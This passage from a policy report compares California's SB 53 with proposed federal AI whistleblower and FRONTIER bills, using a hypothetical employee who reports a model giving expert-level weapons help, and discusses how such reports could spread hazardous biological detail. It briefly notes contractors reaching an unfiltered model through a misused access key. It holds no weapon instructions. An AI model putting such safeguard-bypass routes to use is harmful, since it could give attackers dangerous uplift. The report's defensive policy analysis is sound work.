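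It is less certain that the bill covers Ruth's report to the California Attorney General. The bill lists the Attorney General without specifying which one, but this is presumably the federal office. The state office could still count as a "law enforcement agency", since the bill does not limit that term to federal agencies. AIWI wants Congress to add state Attorneys General expressly, so an employee would be unwise to rely on this reading. Ruth could remove the doubt by also reporting to a federal agency or a member of Congress.

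She would have a good danger report. Hundreds of staff still use the model, and the company has told the public that none of its models adds much to a textbook. A reasonable person could see this as an inadequate response to a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon. Her case would be harder if the company had limited access to a dozen people and commissioned an outside review, even if she thought it should have done more.

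Several facts that would defeat her danger report under SB 53 would matter less under the federal bill. The bill has no minimum number of victims, so it could protect a report about an attack likely to harm 40 people, or about many separate attackers who each harm a few. It does not exclude a federal agency's lawful use of a model. It also does not expressly exclude publicly available information, although a company could fairly argue that a model poses no substantial danger if a search engine would help an attacker just as much.

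The bill would do less for her violation report, because the company's misleading statement breaks SB 53, a state law, and the bill covers only violations of federal law. She would have to argue that the statement also broke a federal rule, such as the general ban on deceptive business practices. She would therefore want both laws, and she could probably use them together, because the federal bill has no clause displacing state law, though it also has none expressly preserving it.

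| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Frontier developers | Anyone in commerce who pays the person for work |
| People who can report a danger | Employees responsible for critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Danger they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
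| Violations they can report | SB 53's publishing and reporting rules; section 1102.5 covers other laws | Federal law connected with AI |
| Weak security | Only as part of a catastrophic risk or violation | Protected for state-of-the-art AI |
| Outside recipients | California Attorney General, federal authorities | US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| Company duties before any dispute | Notices to staff; anonymous channel at large developers; no contracts that block reports | None, though contracts cannot waive the employee's rights |
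| Employee's first step after retaliation | Lawsuit, with early court orders available | Labor Department complaint, then federal court after 180 days |
| Money | Legal fees; other damages disputed | Double back pay, compensatory damages, legal costs |
| Compulsory arbitration | Not banned | Banned |

SB 53 would still help an employee more before she reports, and the federal bill would help her more afterwards, particularly if she has lost a large salary.

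### AIWI's other proposals

For biological risk, AIWI's most useful proposal concerns outside evaluators. As written, the bill would protect a virologist at an evaluation firm if the firm dismissed her for reporting a danger at a developer, because the danger does not have to be her employer's fault. The bill would not stop the developer from cutting off her access or ending its work with the firm. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to any person or organisation that a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also treat any entity that can influence such a person's work through a contract as an employer.

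They draw on the history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. The Labor Department read it narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held, in *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. AI evaluators could face years of similar disputes if Congress passes the bill unchanged. But AIWI's wording may be too broad, since a commercial customer testing an unreleased model also has access under a written agreement.

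AIWI would also protect reports that a company has broken a state law on AI, so Ruth could seek the federal remedies for her violation report. Without this protection, an employee who reports a false statement about biological risk would get double back pay only if the statement also broke a federal law.

The bill provides double back pay but does not specify whether equity counts, and courts have not settled the question. AIWI cites self-reported data that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer lost a year of that pay and a court excluded equity, she would get between about $480,000 and $620,000, roughly what she had lost. If the court included equity, she would get about $1.1 million. Without a rule on equity, double back pay may therefore only replace what she lost and not penalize the employer.

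AIWI also proposes a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for an individual who retaliates and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion could pay up to $50 million for one violation, compared with $10,000 under California law. Individuals who retaliate on purpose could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the employee had reported a danger to public health, safety or national security. The prison terms could discourage managers from disciplining people who mishandle hazardous biological results. The offence would require an intent to retaliate, but managers might still fear that a jury would misread their motives. A penalty on the company carries less of this risk.

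Several other amendments respond to the pressures that keep staff quiet:

- **Timing.** If an employer punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, a court would presume retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. California's SB 497 takes this approach. It would have helped Ryan Beiermeister, whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of the concerns she raised, if those concerns counted as a protected report.
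- **Visas.** Withdrawing an employee's visa petition because she made a report would count as retaliation. Once she had credible evidence of it, the government would let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending.
- **Contracts.** Employers could not maintain an agreement that staff might reasonably read as forbidding a report. The current bill overrides such an agreement only when someone relies on her rights, which does little for an employee who believes the agreement and never speaks. The amendment would affect clauses like the one Google has left in its older contracts.
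- **Early relief.** A court could restore an employee's position while her case continued. The aviation procedure already allows the Labor Department to order provisional reinstatement if its investigators find reasonable cause, so the bill is stronger here than AIWI's analysis suggests.

### The bill's progress in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version on the same day as Grassley's. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the House bill went to the Committee on Education and Workforce. No committee in either chamber appears to have voted on either version since.

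In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons tried to bypass the committees by offering text nearly identical to the bill's as an amendment to the annual defence bill (S.Amdt. 6115). Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They say the amendment extended the proposal to contractors, but the original bill already covered them.

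In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) calls the request an attempt and lists the bill as still pending on 5 November. Public accounts do not appear to record who objected. If the request had succeeded, the bill would still have needed to pass the House.

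As of early December, there appears to be no public confirmation of whether the final defence bill includes the whistleblower text. Negotiations were still open in November, when lawmakers were pressing to add export controls on AI chips. If neither the defence bill nor any other bill includes the text, it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

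The November elections changed who will decide whether the bill passes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Grassley, a Republican, will presumably lose the chair of the Judiciary Committee and much of his influence over the Senate's timetable. The bill has Democratic co-sponsors, and an NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily on more than half of voters. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' authority, and a labour bill about AI could easily be held up by disputes between them.

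The new majorities have also promised investigations of technology companies. These could make Congress more interested in hearing from the companies' staff, possibly before a law protects everyone who comes forward.

### From the Great American AI Act draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 113, on retaliation, covered the same people as Grassley's bill and offered the same remedies. But it left out security vulnerabilities and defined an AI violation only as a breach of federal law, without the Grassley bill's provision on dangers.

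Section 113 also protected any disclosure that would be lawful under the main whistleblower provisions for federal workers, which cover violations of any law and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If a court applied these provisions to private employees, the draft would have protected more disclosures than Grassley's bill. Staff would have been protected if they reported a danger without criticising the company's response, and perhaps if they reported a breach of state law. But the draft was much less clear than Grassley's bill, because the provisions refer to federal employees and job applicants. A company could therefore have argued that its own staff cannot make a disclosure under them.

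The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents it as part of the Great American AI Act framework (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

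None of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections is about retaliation, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists no whistleblower provision. The sponsors do not appear to have explained the omission. The most likely reason is that employment law belongs to a different committee, Education and Workforce, which has had Obernolte's own whistleblower bill since 2025. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft took its whistleblower provisions from existing bipartisan bills, so splitting the package may have returned those provisions to the original bills.

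Either bill could pass without the other. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and that the House could combine the pieces into one bill for a vote in December. A combined bill could restore the protections, but FRONTIER alone would override parts of SB 53 without giving insiders anything comparable.

### What pre-emption would leave of SB 53

Grassley's bill does not seek to pre-empt (override) state law, but the other two texts do. Sacha Haworth of the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling."

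That draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as what a developer does with a model before releasing it, including deciding whether the model meets safety thresholds. DLA Piper thought this could apply to several states' frontier AI laws. SB 53's ban on retaliation might have survived because it regulates how a company treats its employees, though a company could have argued otherwise. The pre-emption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, while the draft's own whistleblower protections had no expiry date.

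The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is more precise, and its pre-emption has no expiry date. Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: developers' disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits, and developers' reports of safety incidents to government. SB 53 already exists, so a state might argue that "new" covers only future laws, or only duties that go beyond the federal ones. But the official summary names SB 53 as a target, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and a court would probably take that into account.

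Because SB 53's publishing rules fit the clause closely, California probably couldn't enforce its requirements for risk frameworks and incident reports, or its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Employees could then hardly claim to be reporting a violation of those rules, so SB 53 would no longer protect reports of violations.

The protection for danger reports should survive FRONTIER, whose clause concerns disclosure and reporting "by a developer". The protection covers disclosure by an employee, and it depends on a definition of catastrophic risk in the Labor Code, separate from the publishing rules. Ruth could therefore still take her results to the California Attorney General, and the company still could not dismiss her for doing so. The company might argue that protecting such reports in effect forces it to disclose its test results, but that argument seems weak because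 the law only requires the company not to retaliate against her.

The internal channel is more exposed because it requires large developers to send updates to the person who reported. FRONTIER's clause covers disclosure to any state, member of the public "or other person" about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company could argue that an employee awaiting an update is such a person. The bill does not expressly preserve state laws against retaliation, and Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that does.

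California's general whistleblower law would make up some of the loss. FRONTIER expressly preserves state laws of general application, and section 1102.5 protects reports of federal as well as state violations. An employee in California could report that a developer had broken FRONTIER's rules, such as the requirement to publish and follow a risk framework.

Ruth might still lose her violation report, because FRONTIER's ban on false statements is narrower than SB 53's. It covers only statements that a developer knows are inaccurate and makes in the report it must publish when it deploys a model. Her company has not released the model, and it made its claim in a periodic risk report. FRONTIER would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of risks from internal use about every three months. If the company repeated the claim in that summary, she could argue that it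 had broken the general federal law against lying to the government.

In exchange, FRONTIER would give officials a power that California's Attorney General does not have under SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals, and each violation could cost $10 million a day. A danger report like Ruth's could reach someone able to act on it even if the company had broken no rule. But the risk would have to be "present or impending", and the risk from an unreleased model with good security might not qualify.

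The bill would also set up a confidential federal channel through which members of the public could report critical safety incidents. It would have the same weaknesses as California's portal.

Ruth would be best protected if Congress passed both bills. A breach of FRONTIER would then count as a violation of federal law under Grassley's bill, so she could report it in any state and claim double back pay if her employer retaliated. If only FRONTIER passed, a scientist in a state without a law like New York's might have no clear protection for reporting that her employer had broken the new federal rules.

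FRONTIER may also leave room for the mandatory safety standards that California proposed in November, because a state rule requiring a company to act on a dangerous biological result would not be about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would probably contest this, citing a part of section 9 that preserves state rules on the use of AI only if those rules impose no substantive duties on developers over training, evaluation or release.

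## How could a whistleblower's report spread hazardous biological detail?

State and federal law specify who may receive Ruth's report about her company's model, but contain much less about what those people may do with it. Her report could be one sentence or several hundred pages of transcripts, and more people would probably handle it than she expects.

### Instructions, weaknesses and attention

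The worst outcome is a leak of instructions, meaning the questions and answers in the transcripts. Once leaked, they can't be taken back, and one capable reader may be enough to cause harm. How dangerous they are depends on whether the answers are right. A novice can't ask a transcript follow-up questions, so it helps them less than the model would. But if an expert led the conversation, the transcript includes questions a novice could not have thought of.

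A report can also do harm without containing any biology, by revealing a weakness in a model already on sale, such as a way around its safeguards. While Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractor platforms, anyone with access could have learned from a sentence naming those platforms that their questions would not be blocked. This harm usually ends when the company fixes the weakness, so a leak matters much more before the fix. If the developer has published the model's weights, however, it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

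A whistleblower's report can do harm by attracting attention, even if no hazardous detail leaks. If a headline reported that a model gave novices real help with one class of agent, someone who wants a weapon would learn which tool to try and where to start. This harm is the hardest to measure, because a person who follows up a headline leaves no record of having read it, and the hardest to avoid, because a warning has to draw somebody's attention to the danger.

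### Inside the company

If Ruth uses her company's anonymous process, the staff who run it and any colleagues they consult will read her report first. Their employment contracts require them to keep company information confidential.

SB 53's rule on quarterly sharing with officers and directors makes no exception for hazardous content, and the text of section 1107.1 on FindLaw doesn't specify whether a summary is enough. A court would probably accept a company circulating a summary and letting directors read the full report in a secure room. However, a careless company could email the full report to directors who mostly work elsewhere. Directors have a legal duty to protect the company's confidential information, but few of them could tell which pages are dangerous.

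Reporting internally adds relatively little risk because the company already holds the transcripts. It is also the route most likely to get a weakness fixed before outsiders hear of it, if the company acts.

### The California Attorney General

A notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations directs workers to a telephone hotline run by the Attorney General. Transcripts are hard to share by phone, so the hotline at first limits how much hazardous detail spreads. But if officials take the call seriously, they will ask for documents, which could contain that detail.

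Section 1102.7, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires the Attorney General to refer each hotline call to the appropriate government authority. The office, or the agency that takes the referral, must keep the caller's disclosures confidential "during the initial review", including the names of the caller and the employer. The section has no rule for the period after that review. It also covers only hotline disclosures, so it would not apply if Ruth sent a letter or met an official in person.

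Under section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of SB 53, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services "may transmit" covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When they do, they "shall strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security.

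A biological hazard is a risk to public safety, so officials would have to consider it. But they could then send the full transcripts and still comply. The Act does not require them to remove anything, does not restrict what the recipients do next and sets no penalty for a careless transfer. The flexibility has a purpose, because health officials may need the details quickly in an emergency.

The Act is stricter about what companies submit. When a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use, the office must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know" and protect the document from unauthorised access. No equivalent rule covers an employee's report to the Attorney General, which is odd because Ruth's report on the same unreleased model would probably contain far more detail than the company's summary.

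In section 6 of the Act, the Legislature found that employees' reports may contain information that could threaten public safety if it became public. Section 22757.13(f) therefore exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot use that law to obtain Ruth's report. The exemption lets officials refuse a request but does not forbid them to release the report voluntarily. It also does not apply to every copy of the report. A copy at a federal agency would come under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions, and the Legislature has separate rules for its records. A programmer who is not a covered employee would probably have to rely on the Public Records Act's older exemption for complaints to the Attorney General.

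There may be more copies of a report because nobody is clearly in charge, and officials might send it to several agencies to find one that will act. LawAI also urges the state to give the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services access to specialised expertise, and any outside specialist they consult will need to see the transcripts.

Section 22757.14(d) governs what the public will learn. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. It may not include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, a covered employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security, or anything that another law prohibits. This is a ban, whereas the rule on transfers only requires officials to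 consider such risks.

Instructions are therefore unlikely to appear in the annual report. Its small numbers could still help identify the developer or the whistleblower, because few companies have covered employees. If the first edition counted two reports and described one as concerning biological weapons, readers could narrow its source to a handful of developers, and the developer concerned might guess which employee had written it.

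The Attorney General may also want to use a report in court. According to the Los Angeles Times, Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Insiders' accounts would be valuable evidence for such a claim. If the state relied on Ruth's report in a similar case, the company's lawyers would normally get to see it, and parts of it could enter the court file.

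### Federal agencies and Congress

SB 53 also protects reports to "a federal authority" but, as Luskin notes, does not specify which agencies qualify. Ruth would have to choose one herself and might send transcripts to an office with no secure way to store them.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let her choose from even more recipients, including every member of Congress. The bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, has no rule on handling hazardous technical content, such as a requirement to leave it out, a secure route for sending it or a limit on whom recipients may share it with. Someone who emailed the full transcripts to all 535 voting members of Congress would have the same protection as someone who described the danger to one trained official, unless a secrecy law forbade the email. Congress could use as a model the rules for federal workers with classified information, who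 already have a shorter list of permitted recipients.

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in debate or in committee. Only colleagues could punish a member who read a transcript containing hazardous detail into the record. Few members would do this knowingly, and they are more likely to publish such detail because they don't understand it. In November 2006 the US government took down a website of captured Iraqi documents after weapons experts warned that some of them described nuclear research in dangerous detail. Members of Congress had pressed for the release. The documents did not come from a whistleblower, but the officials who published them had failed to recognise the hazard.

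Unlike California, the federal executive branch can classify information it controls if the information concerns weapons of mass destruction and its release would damage national security. Criminal penalties then help keep it secret. But Ruth could not count on an agency classifying her report, and classification would not retrieve any copies she had sent elsewhere.

### The Labor Department and the courts

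If the company fires Ruth and she challenges the firing, the federal bill would require the Labor Department to notify each person named in her complaint, including the employer. The bill does not limit how much of her evidence the notices may repeat. A manager she named would receive one even if he had since moved to a competitor.

A lawsuit gives both sides reasons to use the transcripts. Ruth has to show that she had reasonable cause to believe in the danger, and the company will want to show that the model's help was trivial. If the case went to a jury, the jurors would also see whatever the judge admitted.

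American court files are generally public unless a judge seals them. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill has a sealing rule for hazardous content, so the parties would rely on the courts' ordinary rules. SB 53 also provides for early relief, so Ruth may file her best evidence before anyone has agreed how to protect it.

The company will usually want its test results sealed as trade secrets, which helps keep hazardous detail out of the public record. But a judge who hears only about trade secrets will decide whether publication would hurt the company, and may never consider whether the text could help an attacker.

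Private arbitration would keep the evidence out of public files. The federal bill's ban on compulsory arbitration would help dismissed employees considerably, but it would also bring more of these disputes into open court.

Litigation also makes companies keep documents longer. Mondaq advises AI companies that they may have to preserve documents if they expect an investigation or lawsuit by New York's Attorney General. A developer that planned to delete hazardous transcripts might have to keep them for years.

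### The press

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill regulates what a journalist does with a report, and American courts very rarely stop a publication in advance. In March 1979 the federal government obtained a court order that kept the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The lawsuit made the article famous, and the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

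A published story draws attention to a weakness even if the editor withholds the dangerous details. Reporters usually ask the company for comment before a story appears, which gives it time to fix the weakness, though sometimes only a day or two.

The stops on a report's path carry different risks:

| Stop | Main limit on spreading the contents | Most likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Company's internal process | Contracts and directors' duties | Leaked instructions, if full reports circulate |
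| California Attorney General | Duty to "strongly consider" public safety before passing reports on; public-records exemption | Leaked instructions, through copies sent elsewhere |
| Attorney General's annual report | Ban on content that would compromise public safety | Attention to a promising route |
| Congress | No rule in SB 53 or the federal bill | Attention, or instructions published by mistake |
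| Labor Department complaint | No rule on hazardous content in the bill | Instructions repeated in notices |
| Court file | Judge's power to seal | Instructions filed as evidence |
| Press | Editors' judgement | Attention, or a weakness revealed before the fix |

### The H5N1 dispute

No insider appears to have publicly disclosed biological evidence from an AI developer, so there is no public record of how officials handle such evidence. A leak from a confidential report might also never become known. The evidence therefore has to come from related cases. The best-documented one about hazardous biology is a dispute over two scientific papers.

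In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on the transmissibility of H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. The board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. According to *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012), an article in *mBio*, the board had heard from influenza and public health experts and judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits.

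The US health department agreed and sent the authors and editors the recommendations, which the government statement reposted by Avian Flu Diary (2011) describes as "non-binding".

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their results. They then revised both papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March in a closed session that included a classified briefing. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific revision.

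CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reported that the vote would likely change the course of an international discussion in London that week. In April, Collins announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012) that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. The Dutch government was still reviewing Fouchier's work, so the U.S. decision did not settle the matter. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

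The majority concluded that the revised papers did not seem to enable misuse in the near term and could help public health. They worried that redaction would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters considered Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that its benefits would arrive soon. Eighteen specialists who had the full text, the researchers' explanations and a secret briefing still split two to one over whether the paper was dangerous. An official in Sacramento who has to "strongly consider" the risk of forwarding Ruth's transcripts would make the same kind of judgement with much less help.

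The reversal also suggests that a first estimate of a hazard can be too high, since the authors' clarifications helped change the board's view. But if the dissenters were right, the first estimate was correct and the board was wrong to revise it. The public evidence is not enough to tell which view is right.

Redacting the papers would have kept the instructions out of print, but the public learned from the request, months before publication, that the papers contained something worth hiding. Officials could similarly alert people to hazardous detail in a whistleblower's report by visibly suppressing it.

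Both sides agreed that the United States lacked a secure way to give sensitive scientific detail to people with a legitimate need for it. The board expected creating one to raise difficult legal questions. Thirteen years later, California enacted SB 53, which did not include such a system for employees' reports.

Ruth's transcripts would be easier to withhold than the H5N1 papers in one respect. The details' value to health officials who track influenza around the world partly persuaded the board's majority. Few people have a beneficial use for a model's answers about a weapon, and most of them are the developer's staff or officials investigating the company. However, in the H5N1 case, authors and journals were willing to wait, whereas a dismissed employee and her former employer may not agree on anything.

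### The 2022 gun-permit exposure

A data leak at the California Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, is more direct evidence about custody of sensitive records. On 27 June 2022 the department published an interactive page of firearms statistics on a website meant to show only "aggregated, anonymized" data. An analyst had also loaded the underlying records, including the names of applicants for concealed-carry permits, and an incorrect security setting let visitors download the records.

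The department hired the law firm Morrison Foerster to investigate. In *Report of Investigative Findings and Recommendations*, the firm's investigators Cohen, Michael and Wong (2022) found that the page had exposed confidential data on about 192,000 people for less than 24 hours. Visitors downloaded all or part of the dataset about 2,734 times, from 507 internet addresses.

Staff and executives had reviewed drafts of the page for four months without checking the data behind it. On the first evening, a stranger warned Bonta through Twitter. People trying to download the records had already caused the website's server to fail, but staff did not realise this was the cause. The analyst assured superiors that the public could not reach the data. At about 9:30 that night, a senior official had the page put back online with the same records, planning to replace them in the morning. Most of the downloads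 came after that. The analyst replaced the permit records at 6:30 the next morning but overlooked other confidential data, which did not identify people by name and stayed online until shortly before noon.

Cohen and colleagues blamed the exposure on poor training, a lack of technical expertise and weak supervision, and found no bad intent. Bonta called it "a breach of trust" in a press release from the California Department of Justice, and the department committed to carrying out all the investigators' recommendations.

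The same department will also produce the annual report under SB 53, which is another public summary of confidential records. The comparison is limited, though, because a research unit made the 2022 mistake with a large database and unfamiliar software, whereas the SB 53 report may summarise a few documents that lawyers have read. The department has also had four years to improve.

The more worrying similarity is that people failed to recognise what they had. An official summarising Ruth's report might delete her name and the model's answers but leave in a passing remark that tells an expert where to look. The speed of the spread also matters, because people at hundreds of addresses had the permit data before the department understood the problem. The department could at least warn the permit holders, but no warning would have helped if the dataset had been working instructions.

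### Leaks with and without a legal channel

Supporters of whistleblower protection can reply that insiders are able to leak with or without a legal channel. A scientist who has given up on her managers can already send transcripts to a reporter. If she trusts an official to read them and act, she may go to that official instead, and then a few officials would hold the material rather than a newsroom and its outside experts.

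The reply is plausible, but there is little evidence on how often this happens. AIWI's count of anonymous disclosures through journalists ends only two months after SB 53 took effect, which is too soon to tell whether a protected channel draws people away from the press.

A channel will also prompt reports from people who would otherwise have kept quiet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten insiders a year hold hazardous transcripts. Without a channel, one goes to the press and nine do nothing. Each press leak has a 20% chance of releasing the dangerous parts. With a channel, press leaks fall by half and five people report to officials. The drop in press leaks prevents 0.1 dangerous releases a year, so the channel reduces the spread overall only if each official report has less than a 2% chance of releasing the dangerous parts. That break-even point would rise if the channel drew away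 more of the people who would have gone to the press, and fall if it mainly attracted people who would have stayed silent.

Insiders who expect officials to misunderstand a report, as those in AIWI's survey did, or to mishandle it have more reason to go to a journalist. A leak from the Attorney General's office would therefore not only expose sensitive information but might also lead later insiders to avoid the office.

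The comparison should also include leaks from the developers themselves, since hazardous material kept inside a company can still reach people who should not have it. The contractors who misused an Anthropic access key, for example, reached an unfiltered model that could answer new questions, which is potentially worse than a fixed transcript.

California may soon extend its whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom included this change in recommendations he released in November. Some of these people may hold material outside the developer's control, such as transcripts on an evaluation firm's computers, so their reports could be harder to contain than Ruth's. But those copies already exist, and SB 53 does not clearly protect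 a contractor who is worried about them and takes them to an official.

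## How can a report carry the warning without the hazardous detail?

Most of the worst leaks happen only if Ruth sends the transcripts with her report, and she can usually leave them where they are. She could write the report in three layers: an allegation about what the company did, a summary of the test result, and the transcripts. An official can act on the allegation alone, or on the summary without the transcripts.

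### Ruth's report, rewritten

Her allegation, with invented details, contains no biology:

> On 3 March I gave my managers the results of a biological evaluation of a model that the company has not released. On 20 March the company published a risk report stating that none of its models adds much to a textbook. My results contradict that statement. Several hundred staff can still use the model. The records are in the evaluation archive under the project name given below, and the three managers listed there have read them.

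The summary adds the result but not the subject matter:

> We asked 100 volunteers to attempt the same harmless stand-in task. Of the 50 who used the model, 20 completed it, compared with 10 of the 50 who had only a search engine. Six outside specialists then questioned the model, and five rated its help as equal to an expert's. I have left out the task, the type of agent and the stage of work, but I will give them to a qualified person you name.

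In place of the transcripts she writes only a pointer:

> I have not attached the transcripts. The archive holds 312 files. I can tell a qualified reader which 15 matter most.

The allegation is enough to open an investigation. The California Attorney General could subpoena the archive, as the office did with OpenAI's security records, and interview the managers. The dates let an investigator check whether the managers had the results before the company published its statement. But the allegation doesn't indicate how serious the result is, so a busy official might give it low priority.

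From the summary, an official can decide how urgent the case is and what kind of expert to hire. A statistician would see that the uplift is 20 percentage points with a wide margin of error, and would ask for the company's other tests before calling it an emergency. The comparison with the search-engine group also partly answers the objection that the model only repeated public information. Benchmark results are even easier to summarise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made with the US government's AI centre, CAISSI, to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. If Ruth's company had run a comparable test for biology, she could report the score and the name of the benchmark without repeating any of the questions.

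An investigator needs the transcripts if the company disputes what they contain. The company might argue that the model's answers were wrong, that they contained only textbook information, or that the stand-in task was nothing like weapons work, and the summary can't settle these points. A biologist could read the transcripts at the company's offices and send the investigator a written conclusion, so that no copy leaves the building.

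This arrangement would let the company control which files the biologist sees. Ruth can reduce that risk by listing the files in her report. She could also record a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hashes do not reveal the files' contents, and she would not have to take any documents home. If a listed file had disappeared by the time the biologist arrived, its absence would be evidence.

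If the allegation concerns a safeguard that is still broken, Ruth should send it only to people who can get the safeguard fixed, at least until they have done so.

Ruth should not need the transcripts to keep her legal protection either, since SB 53 requires reasonable cause for her belief, not proof. If she later has to sue, her lawyer can demand the records from the company.

### The intelligence agencies' route to Congress

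Intelligence agencies have a similar problem, because an employee may be unable to describe wrongdoing without disclosing a secret. Section 416 of title 5 of the United States Code, in the copy on congress.wiki, lets employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to Congress by writing to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and then sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

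If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the committees directly. She must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and get instructions for contacting the committees securely. At any time after filing, she may tell a member of either committee that she has made a complaint, and on what date. This minimal notice lets the member ask for the details.

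A complaint filed under a parallel provision in May 2025 against Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, did not reach the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in Congress and on the intelligence committees) until February 2026. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, argued that the law allowed 21 days, according to PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*.

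Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes wrote in a letter, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), that the complaint against Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard arrived heavily redacted. Her office had withheld the underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege, and had still not given the complainant the required security instructions. In the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*, the inspector general is quoted blaming the delay on the complexity of the classified material, a government shutdown and a change of inspector general. Gabbard said her acting general counsel had never told her about the instructions.

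The motive is disputed, but a step meant to protect secrets delayed the complaint, and that step depended on the person accused. Section 416 lets an agency head with a conflict of interest return a complaint so that someone else can handle it, but the agency head decides whether there is a conflict. If Congress built a similar route for biological reports, neither the company nor any agency that had tested the model should control the security instructions.

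Ruth cannot use this route because she does not work for an intelligence agency or one of its contractors, and an urgent concern has to relate to an intelligence activity involving classified information. The procedure also assumes that an inspector general can judge within two weeks whether a complaint is credible. That may be realistic for a complaint about withheld documents, but assessing one about a biological trial would need a specialist. Even within the intelligence agencies, Congress has had to consider who has the final say on what counts as urgent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*.

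### The EU AI Office's reporting tool

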